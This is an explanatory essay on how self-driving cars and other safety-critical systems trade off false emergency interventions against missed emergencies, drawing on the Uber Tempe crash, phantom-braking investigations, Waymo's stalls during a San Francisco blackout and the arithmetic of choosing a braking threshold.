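# Emergency interventions and performance in safety-critical AI: self-driving cars, health care and energy

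## What is an emergency intervention, and why must it be rare?

Engineers increasingly use machine learning in systems that can kill people, such as self-driving cars, insulin pumps and software that helps run power grids. These systems have to do their jobs without hurting anyone. Either requirement is easy to meet if you ignore the other. A car that never leaves the garage is safe but useless, so requiring a car to be safe is meaningful only if it is also required to drive.

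In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driving systems, call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. They point out that no car in traffic can meet this definition. A car in the middle lane of a highway, with others ahead, behind and on both sides, cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and a rule against ever being there "amounts to staying in the parking lot". Milder rules can fail the same way. If a car changed lanes only when the gap was so large that every other driver could carry on undisturbed, it would end up blocking traffic in most places. They therefore ask that a safety rule be useful as well as sound, where "sound" means that it agrees with how people understand a driver's duty of care.

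Amnon Shashua, who runs Mobileye, said in The Register's *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (2018), "No city would accept autonomous cars if they create traffic jams." Mobileye has a commercial interest in rules that let its cars drive assertively, but regulators also ask for cars that protect people and keep traffic moving. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, requires a vehicle to give the highest priority to protecting human life, brake or swerve to avoid foreseeable collisions, and adapt to the traffic around it, for instance by not disrupting its flow.

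### The four outcomes

An emergency intervention is an abrupt action that overrides normal operation to prevent imminent harm. In a car it usually means full braking, and occasionally a swerve. In ordinary driving, the EU regulation generally limits vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers to 2.4 metres per second squared of acceleration or braking, but emergency operation may exceed this limit.

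An emergency intervention system can make two kinds of error. A false activation is an intervention when there is no emergency, which drivers call phantom braking. A missed emergency is one in which the system intervenes too late or not at all, as when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

| | The system intervenes | The system does not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergency** | Needed intervention: the car avoids the collision or hits more slowly | Missed emergency (including an intervention that comes too late) |
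| **No emergency** | False activation | Normal operation |

Anyone can eliminate one of the two errors by ignoring the other. A safety monitor, for example, is a separate and usually simpler component that watches a controller and can override it. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) want a monitor to be "sensitive", meaning that it prevents collisions across a wide range of typical conditions, and "tolerant", meaning that it steps in only when it must. A monitor can be sensitive by never letting the car move, or tolerant by never doing anything, but it is hard to be both. Jackson and colleagues think that this takes sophisticated perception of the surroundings, which a simple monitor lacks.

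Real events are also hard to sort into the table. When a car brakes hard and nothing happens, either the braking prevented a collision or there was nothing to prevent, and the road looks the same afterwards. Mobileye distinguishes matters of fact, such as whether there is a car ahead, from judgements, such as whether to yield at a junction. Sensible people can disagree about yielding because it depends on what would happen next. The company's example is a residential street with parked cars on both sides, where a child on a fast electric bike could shoot out at any moment. The safest car would creep along slowly enough to stop even then, but people don't drive like that, because they accept some risk to get down the street. Calling something an emergency therefore involves a judgement about which risks are reasonable, and Mobileye wants regulators to make that judgement explicitly.

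Nearly all driving belongs in the bottom row of the table, so the system has far more opportunities to brake unnecessarily than to brake when it should. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies monitors for a learned driver that produces a new plan ten times a second. A monitor that checks every plan therefore has 36,000 chances an hour to raise a false alarm.

### How a self-driving car drives

A self-driving car repeatedly senses, predicts, plans and acts. Sensing turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a description of the scene, such as the positions of vehicles, cyclists and lane edges. Prediction estimates where the vehicles and people will be in the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and acting turns the plan into commands to the steering, brakes and motor. An error in an early step affects the later ones. If sensing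 misidentifies a shadow as an obstacle, the car may brake for something that does not exist, even though the planning step worked correctly. If prediction has a pedestrian staying on the kerb and she steps off, the car may not respond in time.

Every stage of a self-driving system can use machine learning. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a typical design in which perception alone has eight separate computer vision components, and machine learning may also train the modules that merge their outputs and locate the car. Engineers can build the planner with conventional path-finding or with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score. The control stage can also use either conventional methods or reinforcement learning. Some newer systems combine most of these stages in one network. The driver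 in *Drive the Thoughts* is a vision-language-action model, which produces written reasoning along with its planned path. A learned controller is one whose behaviour comes from training on data; in a car, it can be called the learned driver.

Learned components can rely on misleading cues. The National Academies committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Learned components also make more mistakes on uncommon cases, and they perform worse when conditions after deployment differ from those in the training data. Emergencies are uncommon almost by definition, so a car's learned components are likely to be weakest when an intervention such as emergency braking matters most.

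The sensible response to doubt is usually milder than full braking. If the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the committee suggests that the car slow down and move closer until it can, perhaps turning up its headlights at night. The EU regulation likewise requires the car to anticipate, so that its speed stays stable when a situation could become critical. A car that does this well will seldom need to brake at full force, even when the danger is real. Frequent emergency stops, even justified ones, would therefore suggest that the car keeps noticing things late.

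### Braking for a driver, and driving without one

Most people will encounter emergency intervention as automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes a car when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. Transport Canada says that sensors usually scan the road ahead, the system warns the driver, and the car brakes if the driver does not react in time. The driver can override the braking, for example by turning the wheel, and can sometimes switch the system off, though it comes back on at the next start. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, says the system brakes harder than drivers usually do.

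SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that defines levels 0 to 5, leaves automatic emergency braking (AEB) out of the levels because it provides "momentary intervention" and does not change the driver's role. By contrast, an automated driving system (levels 3 to 5) does all the driving within stated conditions, including avoiding crashes.

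It is acceptable for AEB to miss some emergencies, because a driver is supposed to be braking anyway, and every collision it prevents is a gain over the same car without it. Jackson and colleagues call such systems useful but not sufficient to ensure safety, since they may brake too late. An automated driving system with no human driver has nobody to catch what it misses, so it needs to miss far fewer emergencies than AEB does. It cannot achieve this by stopping for every harmless object, such as a plastic bag.

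Engineers limit the problem by restricting where and when the system drives. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which a system is designed, such as freeways by day in good weather. The car has to recognise when it is leaving that domain, which is difficult because the detector for fog or failing light may itself be a learned component that makes both kinds of error.

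When normal operation is no longer safe, the system switches to a fallback, such as stopping in lane or pulling over. A fallback need not be abrupt. Under the EU regulation, the vehicle should stop in the safest possible place and brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared unless something has failed severely. Stopping from 50 kilometres an hour at that rate takes about three and a half seconds and 24 metres.

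Judging any of this requires a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Developers write one for conventional software, but the National Academies committee observes that a learned component's specification is in effect its set of training examples. That set is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible scene.

A safety case has to fill that gap. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Jackson and colleagues compare it to the reasons for trusting a new skyscraper. Each skyscraper is unique and engineers can't test it by trying to knock it down, so they rely on analysis of its structure. In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing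 fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around a safety case. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. That standard covers both missed and needless interventions, since a competent driver neither runs people over nor brakes hard for no reason.

### What a false activation costs

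First, an unnecessary emergency intervention can cause harm directly. A car that stops suddenly on a clear road endangers whoever is behind it. In May 2023 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began to examine reports that the automatic emergency braking on Daimler trucks of model years 2017 to 2022 was activating unnecessarily. When it moved to an engineering analysis, it listed 347 incidents, 24 of them involving a crash or fire and 13 involving injury. A similar investigation of Honda cars covered 475 reports, three of which alleged a crash, according to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem*. Many of these reports are unproven, and we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing the distance driven. The far higher share of crashes among the truck incidents could be due to the trucks' greater weight, or just to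 which events people chose to report.

Not all phantom braking comes from AEB, so anyone counting false activations has to identify which system braked. Complaints about unexpected braking in Teslas rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022, but NHTSA treated the alleged defect as separate from AEB because it arose only while drivers were using cruise control or Tesla's more advanced driving features.

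Emergency interventions also reduce service. Researchers who study monitors use the term "availability cost" for the performance a system loses when a monitor steps in. This cost is highest for a car that never leaves the garage. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested several monitors on degraded images in a study of camera-based aircraft landing. The monitor that rejects images unlike the training data brought large safety gains on most kinds of degradation, but it also had substantial availability costs, for example in fog. Adding more monitors increased both the safety gain and the availability cost. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores a monitor for cars on the same two quantities and counts every unnecessary intervention against it.

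The third harm is lost trust, which also reduces safety. SWOV warns that drivers will switch off a system that regularly makes mistakes. It gives no figures for how many do, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the protection they lose is substantial. SWOV cites a study of crashes in several European countries in which AEB reduced rear-end collisions by 38 per cent. A driver who switches AEB off after two or three false activations loses that protection for the rest of the trip, so false activations can lead to missed emergencies.

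SWOV also explains why an error rate that is acceptable for a warning can be unacceptable for automatic braking. An occasional unnecessary beep does little damage as long as drivers still trust the system. Unnecessary hard braking can itself cause a crash, so designers of systems that intervene are more likely to accept that the system sometimes fails to act when it should.

Other fields have the same four outcomes under different names. In a hospital, the intervention may be an alarm that calls a nurse to the bedside, or a pump that suspends a drug. A pump that stops insulin needlessly lets the patient's blood sugar climb, and one that fails to stop it when necessary can let blood sugar fall dangerously low. A false alarm, like SWOV's beep, does little harm on its own, but staff who hear too many may stop responding. In a power grid, protective equipment trips (disconnects) a line when it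 detects a fault. A needless trip pushes current onto neighbouring lines, which may already be near their limits. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that nuclear plants have protection and limitation systems that work much like the safety monitor in a car. Tripping a healthy reactor suddenly takes a large source of electricity off the grid, while failing to trip a faulty one risks far greater harm.

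## What goes wrong when a car fails to brake, or stops for no reason?

In the Tempe crash, Uber's automated driving system missed an emergency, and the company's precautions against false activations made the failure worse. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running the experimental system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, some way from the nearest crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from data the car recorded.

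### From detection to impact

None of the sensors failed. The car was doing 44 mph, just under the speed limit, when its radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and about 107 metres ahead. The NTSB calculated that full braking would stop the car in 2.1 seconds, so it had plenty of time to stop. The car never slowed for her, because until the last moment the system did not predict that she would be in the car's path.

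| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
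| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path largely from its type. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Uber had not programmed it to account for the possibility that a pedestrian might intend to cross away from a crosswalk. It could still have detected from the woman's speed and direction that she was crossing, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

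The system also discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object, and then tracked it as if it had just appeared. This probably did more damage than the misclassification. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, and a record of her positions would have shown that she was heading for the car's lane, however the system classified her.

Uber could have foreseen the situation. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and the company trained them for this.

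### The second of suppressed braking

At 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer around the object on the right. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the system classified the situation as an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The first limit is about 70 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity, and police found that the car could brake at an average of about 9 metres per second squared on that road. The second limit is on jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes. A low limit on jerk gives passengers a smooth ride but makes the brakes come on slowly.

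When Uber's system detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

After the pause, the system checked whether it could still avoid the collision without exceeding the two limits. If it could, it braked up to the limits. If it could not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a crash less severe. The system therefore braked more gently in the more dangerous situation. In Tempe the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car was doing 39 mph when it hit her.

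The limit on how quickly braking could build up more than halved the speed the car could lose in 1.2 seconds. The car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.2 metres per second. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared, the most Uber allowed, would have removed 7 × 1.2 = 8.4 metres per second in that time. Under the build-up limit, braking grows by 5 metres per second squared each second, so it would have removed only ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second and would not have reached the maximum in that time.

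| Braking from 43 mph, starting 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed removed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| At once to 7 m/s² | 8.4 m/s | 24 mph |
| Build-up at 20 m/s³ (Uber's limit after the crash) | 7.2 m/s | 27 mph |
| Build-up at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limit at the time) | 3.6 m/s | 35 mph |

These figures assume a fixed time to impact. A braking car arrives later, so each version would have done slightly better than the table shows. The real car slowed from 43 to 39 mph mostly for a right turn that the system had already planned.

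Either the pause or the build-up limit alone was enough to make emergency braking nearly useless here. Without the pause, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph because braking built up slowly. If the car had braked instantly after the pause, it would have had 0.2 seconds to brake, enough to slow it by 1.4 metres per second, or about 3 mph.

Even so, most of the chance to avoid the crash had passed before any of these rules applied. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was a little under 50 metres from her. If the system had predicted her path correctly at that point, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres without breaking either limit, and no emergency would have arisen.

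### What ordinary emergency braking might have done

The Volvo had its own AEB, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving. Both companies gave technical reasons for this. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one set of commands over the other.

Volvo later simulated how this AEB would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. With no reaction from the driver, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. It began to brake 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system had recognised the emergency, so the outcomes differed mainly because of what each system did next.

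In the 17 successful runs, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. This is a strong argument against Uber's rule on softening crashes. A pedestrian keeps moving, so hard braking may save her even when the car can't stop short of her, and a system that doesn't brake hard because it can't stop in time loses that chance.

Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a steady speed. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got a similar result on a test track. It drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

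### The operator as the safeguard

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

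But Uber had made this operator the main safeguard in the situations where its system held back from braking. The system gave her no alert when action suppression began, and its alert 0.2 seconds before impact came too late for anyone to use. Research that the NTSB cites has found that people are poor at monitoring automation, and that they get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer. If so, suppressing false alarms may make operators less attentive, because a car that drives smoothly gives them fewer reasons to keep watching.

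Uber had removed other protections. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the in-car videos of them. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in an experimental system, which will make errors. It objected that Uber combined the pause with a policy of not braking to mitigate a crash, and left so little else to catch a mistake.

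After the crash, Uber shortened the pause and then removed it. It raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up to 20 metres per second cubed, and it allowed the system to brake as hard as it could even if that would only soften a crash. It changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's AEB could stay on. The system now kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and it took into account that pedestrians might cross anywhere. Uber also put a second person back in each car and added a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

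Uber simulated the crash with the new software and reported that the car would have recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. It also reported that false alarms had not increased since it removed the pause. The second result is weaker than it sounds because by then Uber was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed a car needs about a third of the stopping distance it needs at 44 mph, so it should seldom have to brake hard.

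### Braking for nothing

Uber had reason to worry about unexpected braking. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these another vehicle hit the Uber car, and 25 were rear-end crashes. You would expect this pattern from a car that brakes unexpectedly, but also from one that merely stops more often than people do. The NTSB does not say how many of these crashes followed hard braking, or how many human drivers would have had over the same distance.

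NHTSA has since investigated false braking in vehicles that the public already owns. Its Tesla investigation opened in February 2022 and ended on 29 June 2026 without any action by the manufacturer. By then, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the agency and Tesla had received reports about 25,900 of 695,000 Model 3s and Model Ys, or about one car in 27.

In a typical report, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. That is a deceleration of about 1.5 to 9 metres per second squared, which ranges from ordinary slowing to full emergency braking. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA found no collisions, and it judged that the gap to the vehicles behind had not shrunk enough to cause one.

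Some of Tesla's data fitted the theory that the trouble began in mid-2021, when the company stopped combining radar with cameras and relied on cameras alone. Tesla issued software updates in early 2022 to address the braking, and the number of reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have worked, but part of the fall may reflect fading attention, because NHTSA noticed that complaints clustered around a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage. The agency said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

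The absence of collisions among so many reports is still reassuring. It suggests that a brief false activation in a car seldom leads to a crash when a driver is there to cancel it.

Heavy trucks have a worse record. NHTSA opened its investigation of Daimler's Freightliner trucks based on 18 complaints. By October 2025, one death had been reported, along with crashes and injuries, according to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025). Daimler told the agency that the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by about 5 mph.

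NHTSA also compared the AEB systems fitted to these trucks and found that three versions of Detroit Assurance produced false activations at similar rates. OnGuard, a Wabco system that Daimler installed on the same models in the same years, had a significantly lower rate of claims. So false activations depend partly on the system's design. OnGuard isn't necessarily the better system, though, because its lower rate might come from missing more real emergencies.

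In a letter of 27 April, *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Daimler for figures that would help to settle this, including the false positive rate and the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of real emergencies that a detector catches against the share of harmless situations in which it raises an alarm, as the alarm threshold changes. NHTSA also asked for the conditions that trigger each stage of warning and braking, and the recorded speed and braking force for each alleged incident.

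An incorrect radar setting can also cause false braking. In November 2026 Paccar was recalling more than 6,000 Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, according to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*. Their software was failing to save a radar setting and going back to a default that set the radar's position too far to the left. A slow or stationary vehicle in the next lane could then appear to be in the truck's own lane. Paccar estimated that 0.1 per cent of the recalled trucks had the fault and knew of no injuries.

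The Freightliner investigation was still open that month. Land Line also reported that some of the original complaints described a truck stopping completely in its lane, which the Teslas did not do. A stationary truck on a highway is much more dangerous to the traffic behind it than a car that briefly loses 15 mph.

Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and a former adviser to NHTSA, has found phantom braking in driverless cars too. Nobody in a driverless car can press the accelerator to cancel it, so the system has to recover on its own or get help from someone outside the car.

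### When stopping is the hazard

Rules often treat a stationary car as safe. In a March 2018 order, Arizona's governor required driverless cars to be able to reach a "reasonably safe state" after a failure, and gave a complete stop as an example. The usual fallbacks are based on the same assumption, but they can do harm even when the car carries them out gently.

In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street while pulling over, after another driver had knocked her into its path. Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible because it clears the road and protects the people in the car. It is dangerous when someone is under the car, and a system that has not detected the person can't tell the two cases apart. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations, according to Cyprus Mail's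 *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

Staying still would have been better for that pedestrian, but it can also cause trouble, as it did across the same city two years later. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights there. Robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, and many stayed there for some time.

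Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but that a car sometimes asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution when it had few cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars passed through more than 7,000 dark junctions, and the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them. Cars waiting for an answer stood still, which added to the congestion.

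Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so some cars must have stopped more than once. The count probably overstates the problem somewhat, because Waymo told the state regulator that it could not be certain a car had needed remote help without reviewing each stop by hand.

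The company has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If the stoppages had been spread evenly over those eleven hours, there would have been about 145 an hour, or roughly two an hour for each assistant. The true load per assistant would have been higher, since not all 70 would have been on duty and they also covered other cities. Even so, the problem seems to have been timing more than volume. Asking a person for help works well when cars run into trouble at different times for different reasons, but a power cut puts hundreds of cars in the same trouble at once, and they all join the same queue.

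*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), lists at least three stopped cars that directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo's staff or emergency crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo said it knew of two cars that first responders had moved, but the head of the city's emergency department said first responders had moved many. Her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

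In an earthquake the same behaviour could be much more dangerous, because far more people would need ambulances and the roads might be the only way out. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Cyprus Mail that the power cut was "just a shot across the bow". He and Cummings want regulators to impose extra permit requirements once a company's fleet grows beyond a certain size. That seems right, since the hazard in San Francisco came from the number of cars that stopped together, which a test of one car at one dark junction would not have revealed.

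Waymo eventually suspended its service and told its cars to pull over and park. It has since given the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively", expanded training for its hotline staff and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. At a city hearing in March 2026, it would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it had for each car, or when it would add more. Without those figures, outsiders will struggle to judge how the company would cope with another blackout.

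Waymo's cars have continued to get stuck. In early March, witnesses in Culver City, near Los Angeles, saw them repeatedly stop while turning right at one junction, according to FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City*. FOX 11 could not establish the cause. On 4 July 2026, crowds and road closures after San Francisco's fireworks trapped about a dozen Waymos for so long that some ran out of charge. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that one car drove over a lit firework and caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

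Cars that asked for confirmation less often would hesitate less, but people would have fewer chances to catch mistakes, and the cars would sometimes go when they should have waited. Waymo has had problems of that kind too. According to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, Waymo recalled its software in 2026 after one of its cars encountered a flooded road in San Antonio, and it suspended highway rides while it improved how the cars handle construction zones.

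## How is the threshold for intervening chosen?

Sensors rarely show for certain that a collision is coming, so a car's designers must decide how high the estimated probability has to be before the car brakes hard. The standard method compares the expected loss from braking with the expected loss from not braking.

Let p be the probability that the situation is an emergency, given the sensor data. Let C_false be the cost of a false activation and C_miss the cost of a missed emergency, in the same unit. Braking is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Holding back is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Braking is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

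p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false activation and a missed emergency are equally bad, the car should brake when an emergency is more likely than not. If a missed emergency is as bad as 999 false activations, the threshold falls to 1 in 1,000. The car should then brake even at a 1 per cent chance of an emergency, which is ten times the threshold. A system with the right threshold may therefore usually be wrong when it brakes.

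The formula makes several assumptions that do not hold in real driving. One is that the system's probability estimates are accurate. Among all the situations it rates at 0.1 per cent, about one in 1,000 should turn out to be an emergency, and engineers would need thousands of comparable situations to tell 0.1 per cent from 0.3 per cent. Another is that the costs are always the same, although hard braking does more harm with a lorry close behind than on an empty road. Designers can deal with this by raising C_false when someone is following closely, which raises the threshold.

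The formula also assumes that braking always works. If braking prevents only a share e of the harm, C_miss becomes e × C_miss and the threshold rises. With the values above and e at one tenth, it goes from 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent. If braking can't help at all, the car should never brake. Uber's rule against braking to soften a crash in effect set e to zero whenever the car could not avoid the collision entirely. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash suggest that zero was a bad estimate.

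### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and meets one real emergency in 2,000 hours of driving, or 72 million decisions. If the system brakes unnecessarily once in every million decisions when there is no emergency, it produces 72 false activations for each real emergency, or one about every 28 hours. Even if it catches every emergency, only one in 73 of its interventions is necessary.

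These figures are only an illustration, but the problem is general. In this example, a system that is right about 99.99 per cent of harmless moments would still brake falsely 7,200 times per emergency. Whether 72 false activations per emergency are too many depends on how bad a missed emergency is compared with a false activation. The system is well worth having if a missed emergency is as bad as 999 false activations, but it does more harm than good if a missed emergency is only as bad as 50.

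The 72 false decisions may be fewer than 72 separate events. A shadow that triggers braking once will probably trigger it again a tenth of a second later, so the false decisions come in bursts, and each burst is one longer stop.

Changing the threshold moves a system along the curve that NHTSA requested from Daimler. Better sensors or software can raise the whole curve, so that the system catches more emergencies at the same false rate. The best point on the curve depends on how serious each kind of error is. In the example, catching another 1 per cent of emergencies is worth about ten false activations per 2,000 hours, because 1 per cent of 999 is about ten. Those 2,000 hours contain 72 million decisions, so the false rate can rise by only one in 7.2 million.

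Many researchers treat missed detections and false alarms as equally important when they choose a threshold. DiMatteo, Berry and Czarnecki (2020), in *Requirements for Monitoring Inattention of the Responsible Human in an Autonomous Vehicle*, found that this was the usual assumption in work on systems that check whether a driver is paying attention. One common method is to choose the threshold with the largest gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Gating Before Commitment*, used this method for a system that blocks a car's planned manoeuvre when it conflicts with what other vehicles seem to intend. Their threshold caught 63 per cent of the conflicts in the calibration data and wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the cases without a conflict.

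That method gives a percentage point of either error rate equal weight. Because harmless moments far outnumber emergencies, one missed emergency then counts as much as many false alarms. About one in six of Xu and Sankar's calibration examples was a conflict, so the method gave a missed conflict as much weight as roughly five false alarms. With the 72 million decisions in the example, it would give a missed emergency as much weight as 72 million false activations.

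Warnings for drivers are necessary more often than one time in 73, probably because they cover milder dangers, which are more common. Kass's *Unnecessary alarms* reports that about half of the forward collision alarms in recordings of everyday driving were unnecessary. The algorithms had worked as designed, but the drivers barely responded to these alarms or did nothing.

### The cost of another look

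The formula treats each decision as final, but a car can usually take another reading a tenth of a second later. Suppose designers require three readings in a row to agree before the car brakes. This adds 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) travels 4 metres. The car needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If it starts braking 4 metres late, it is still travelling at 8 metres per second (29 km/h) at the point where it would otherwise have stopped.

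Waiting for three alarms in a row before intervening prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent, because whatever caused the first error is usually still there for the next reading. If each reading gave a false alarm one time in 100, and the errors were independent, three in a row would occur one time in a million. But if one false reading has an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, three in a row occur with probability 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64 per cent, so the rule removes only about a third of the false alarms. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in aircraft sensors, where errors in estimating another aircraft's bearing persist over time.

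A rule that requires agreement can also miss real emergencies. Uber's system kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg, so a rule that required three matching classifications in a row would have restarted its count at each change.

Another kind of filter uses two thresholds, a method called hysteresis. The alarm comes on when the estimated risk rises above the upper threshold and goes off only when the risk falls below the lower one, so small fluctuations don't switch it on and off. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a monitor for hazards that depend on social rules, such as an ambulance approaching from behind or a stopped school bus. In 30 minutes of ordinary simulated driving, the filter cut the share of frames with a false alarm from 8.29 to 0.98 per cent.

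At ten frames a second, that leaves about 18 seconds of false alarms in half an hour. This might be tolerable if the alarm only made the car slow gently, but not if it triggered full braking. Cheng and colleagues do not report how much the filter shortened the warning time. There was some to spare, since their monitor raised the alarm an average of 2.5 seconds before the hazard began.

Xu and Sankar also used two thresholds, but they first had to fix a mistake in how their system scored uncertainty. It counted "uncertain" as half a conflict, which caused all nine of its false triggers in 5.9 minutes of normal driving. After they stopped counting uncertainty as evidence of conflict and added the second threshold, false triggers fell from 1.54 to 0.341 a minute. In a replay of a real crash, in which a car drifted off a rural road after passing a pickup, both versions of the system intervened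 about 70 milliseconds after the drift began.

The new rate is based on two triggers in the same 5.9 minutes, so it is very imprecise, and it would still mean about 20 triggers an hour. The mistake was to treat a reading that gives no information as a 50 per cent probability of an emergency, when it should leave the probability where it was, which in ordinary driving is close to zero.

### How drivers adapt

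When a person is supervising, the harm from each error also depends on how that person reacts to it. In *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020), 48 people drove through a simulated suburb with automatic emergency braking that missed hazards, braked for nothing or worked perfectly. They then faced a potentially fatal failure of the system. Drivers with less sensitive braking were more vigilant and handled the failure better. Drivers did significantly worse when the car did more of the driving, regardless of how the braking erred.

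An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system that sometimes misses harmless hazards may keep its driver ready for a dangerous one. This doesn't show that designers should make AEB miss more, because the experiment tested only how drivers cope when the braking fails. A less sensitive system fails more often, so it could still lead to more crashes overall. A simulator session also can't show what drivers do after months with a system, including whether they switch it off.

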